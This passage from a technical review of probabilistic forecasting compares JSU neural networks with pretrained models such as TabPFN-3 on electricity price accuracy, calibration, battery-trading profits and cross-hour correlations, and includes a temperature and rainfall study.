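TabPFN-3's free distribution shape contributes little to its gain. Its median had a 12% to 14% lower absolute error than the JSU networks' median. The ratio of CRPS to absolute error in Germany was 0.727 for TabPFN-3 and 0.734 for the JSU networks, and the ratios differed by about 1% in the other markets too. The median of an earlier version, TabPFN-2, had an absolute error of 12.62 in Germany, nearly the same as TabPFN-3's. But its CRPS was 9.55, a ratio of 0.757, so its unrestricted distribution was worse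 than the JSU relative to its accuracy at the centre.

In Spain, Mitra and the JSU networks predicted the centre almost equally well, with absolute errors of 12.64 and 12.66 and a root mean squared error of 19.07 for both. The JSU networks' CRPS was 4% lower, so modelling the distribution directly can help even when it doesn't improve the prediction of the centre. Mitra's conformal intervals are symmetric and depend on past errors, not on the next day's inputs, whereas the JSU can change its width and skew with the weather and demand forecasts.

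Pretraining alone was not enough to beat the JSU networks. Moirai-2 had the worst CRPS in all three markets, and it is the only model in the table that cannot use forecasts of demand or renewable generation. Chronos-2 can use them, and it beat the JSU networks in Poland but not in Germany or Spain. Some of Chronos-2's training data were real time series, so Lipiecki and Weron could not rule out that they included part of the test period.

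TabPFN-3 has about 58 million parameters, compared with 0.4 million for a JSU network, but users do not have to train it or search for hyperparameters. It is not free for commercial use, which may matter to electricity traders. Lipiecki and Weron list no such restriction for TabPFN-2, which also beat the JSU networks in every market.

### Temperature and rain

Brettin and Zanna compared a quantile network with a normal-output network at 1,501 weather stations. The networks estimated each station's daily maximum temperature from sea-level air pressure and the heights of two pressure levels in the atmosphere. The inputs came from the same day, so the task was not strictly forecasting, but it tests the output distribution in the same way. The training data ran from 1960 to 2010 and the test data from 2016 to 2020.

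The quantile network was better calibrated than the normal network at 278 of the 350 stations in North and South America, judged by how far the PIT histogram was from flat. But the histogram was consistent with a uniform distribution at only 55 of these stations for the quantile network and 11 for the normal network.

The quantile network had the lower CRPS at 836 of the 1,501 stations, but the difference was statistically significant at only 19. The test may have missed some real differences because it appears to resample the days separately for each network, which ignores that the same days are hard to forecast for both networks. A Diebold–Mariano test would usually detect smaller effects.

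The temperature distributions were often skewed where the quantile network clearly helped. In Tampa and Sacramento, for example, the network allowed for unusually cold winter days without widening the whole distribution. A JSU can represent this kind of skew, but Brettin and Zanna did not test one. Each station also had at least 10,950 training days, about nine times as many as the German price networks had. A network that learns 19 separate quantiles might lose some of its advantage with only four years of data.

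The result was much clearer for rainfall. On 22,028 satellite observations, the quantile network had a substantially lower CRPS than the normal network, which did worse than a network that predicted only a single value. Rainfall cannot be negative, and its distribution is very skewed. A JSU could fit the skew but would still give some probability to negative rainfall, so forecasters need a different distribution family or a method that assumes no fixed distribution.

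### Better scores, lower profits

Lipiecki and Weron also used the price forecasts to simulate trading with a one-megawatt-hour battery. The owner buys in one hour and sells in a later one, loses 5% of the energy in charging and another 5% in discharging, and pays €25 per cycle. If the median forecasts are €40 for the cheap hour and €120 for the expensive one, the expected profit is 0.95 × 120 − 40/0.95 − 25, or about €47. The owner trades only if the expected profit is positive.

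The owner can also set price limits using the prediction intervals, as in the earlier battery test by Marcjasz and colleagues. Here the two orders are linked, so the exchange carries out both or neither. A narrower interval gives stricter limits and fewer trades, so the 50% interval is the most cautious setting. In the earlier test, wide intervals were more cautious because a trade also had to be profitable at the limit prices.

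The table shows total profits in Germany over the five years, in euros. TabPFN-TS-3 is a version of TabPFN-3 that first builds additional features from the time series.

| Limits | JSU networks | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-TS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130,434 | 131,919 | 132,716 |
| 90% interval | 122,825 | 121,026 | 125,903 |
| 80% interval | 114,197 | 108,730 | 114,705 |
| 70% interval | 104,520 | 99,013 | 105,989 |
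| 60% interval | 95,842 | 90,787 | 94,907 |
| 50% interval | 86,123 | 80,768 | 85,416 |

With 60% and 50% intervals, the JSU networks earned more than every version of TabPFN in all three markets. In Spain, they also earned more with 80% and 70% intervals. With 50% intervals in Spain, they earned €46,714, compared with €39,610 for TabPFN-3, even though TabPFN-3 had a 12% lower CRPS.

These profits do not show that the JSU describes risk better. For every method in the table, stricter limits reduced total profit because they prevented more good trades than bad ones. A forecaster with wider intervals has looser limits at the same nominal level, so more orders go through. The JSU networks had larger errors, so if their calibration was similar to TabPFN-3's, their intervals must have been wider. Consistent with this, the JSU networks completed 1,346 trades with 80% intervals in Germany, more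 than TabPFN-3.

Exaggerating the width of the intervals can even raise the strategy's profit. If the owner using TabPFN-3's forecasts had made the 50% intervals enormous while keeping the same medians, every order would have been filled and the profit would have risen from €80,768 to €131,919. Lipiecki and Weron note that these profits are not proper scores. A fairer test of caution would compare the methods at the same number of trades, or at the same average loss on the worst days.

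Without limits, profit depends only on the medians, and large differences in accuracy had little effect on it. TabPFN-3's absolute error in Germany was 14% lower than the JSU's, but its profit was only 1% higher. The owner mainly needs to identify a cheap hour and an expensive one, which is possible even if every forecast price is €10 too low.

### Twenty-four distributions are not a joint distribution

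A battery owner's profit depends on the difference between two prices, so the owner needs to know how the errors in the two price forecasts are related. If each error has a standard deviation of €20, the difference has a standard deviation of €28 when the errors are independent and €13 when their correlation is 0.8. A network that outputs a separate JSU for each hour gives the same 24 distributions in both cases, so the owner cannot tell from them which figure applies.

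For a company that buys the same amount of electricity in every hour, positive correlation between hourly price errors increases the risk. With a standard deviation of €20 in each hour, the average price over the day has a standard deviation of €4 if the errors are independent, but €18 if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. If all 24 hours have perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, the chance that every price falls inside its interval is 0.9²⁴, or 8%, with independent errors and 90% with perfectly correlated errors.

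Hirsch (2025), in *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, used regression models, not neural networks, to measure the effect of modelling these correlations. The table shows results for German prices from 2021 to 2023. A joint 95% band should contain all 24 prices on 95% of days, and the log score is calculated for the whole day.

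| Model | Dependence between hours | CRPS | Log score | Joint 95% band coverage | Band width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shape and width | none | 20.46 | 128.8 | 76.8% | €193 |
| Constant shape and width | correlated | 20.46 | 97.2 | 73.5% | €175 |
| Separate distribution for each hour | none | 21.09 | 116.1 | 97.9% | €522 |
| Separate distribution for each hour | added afterwards | 20.30 | 92.3 | 96.4% | €463 |
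| All 24 hours fitted together | none | 23.36 | 111.6 | 90.5% | €296 |
| All 24 hours fitted together | correlated | 26.50 | 88.1 | 91.2% | €361 |

For the simplest model, adding correlations between hours leaves the CRPS unchanged because this score evaluates each hour separately. The log score improves by 31.6 nats per day, or about 1.3 per hour, whereas replacing a JSU with a normal distribution worsened it by about 0.21 nats in the 18:00 example. A forecaster who needs the joint distribution may gain far more from modelling the correlations than from choosing a better distribution family for each hour.

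The simplest model's joint bands contained too few days, and became slightly worse when Hirsch added correlations, because its normal distribution and constant width did not suit the volatile market. Fitting the 24 hours and their correlations together gave the best log score but worsened the CRPS from 23.36 to 26.50. Adding the dependence afterwards gave most of the log score improvement without making the hourly forecasts worse.

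This last approach uses a Gaussian copula, which links separate distributions through correlated normal variables. It suits the JSU particularly well because Johnson's transformation already turns each price into a standard normal variable. The forecaster transforms past prices, using the parameters forecast for each one, and calculates the correlations between hours. To simulate a day's prices, the forecaster draws 24 normal values with these correlations and transforms them back, so each hour keeps its own JSU distribution. The dependence in a Gaussian copula fades for very extreme values, so this approach may understate how often prices spike in several hours together.

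Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron combined a JSU network with a Gaussian copula for the German intraday market, where trading continues until shortly before delivery. They forecast how the price of electricity for a given hour would move during the last three hours of trading. A simulated wind farm owner used these price paths to decide when to buy or sell the difference between the day-ahead and updated wind forecasts.

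The JSU method was best in three of eight comparisons of price paths, which used several scores for daytime and night-time hours. A simpler method that adds past sequences of errors to a linear point forecast was best in the other five.

The JSU method nevertheless earned the most in all four German grid zones. On a scale where 0% is the worst possible timing of trades and 100% is the best, it reached 65% to 67%, which was 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points above the next-best method. Trading at a fixed time gave about 50%. In grid operator TenneT's zone, the lead was worth about €400 over the 200 test days for an owner with 0.1% of the zone's wind capacity. Marcjasz, Serafin and Weron did not test a normal-output network with the same copula, so the lead may come from the network's better use of its inputs rather than from the JSU's shape.
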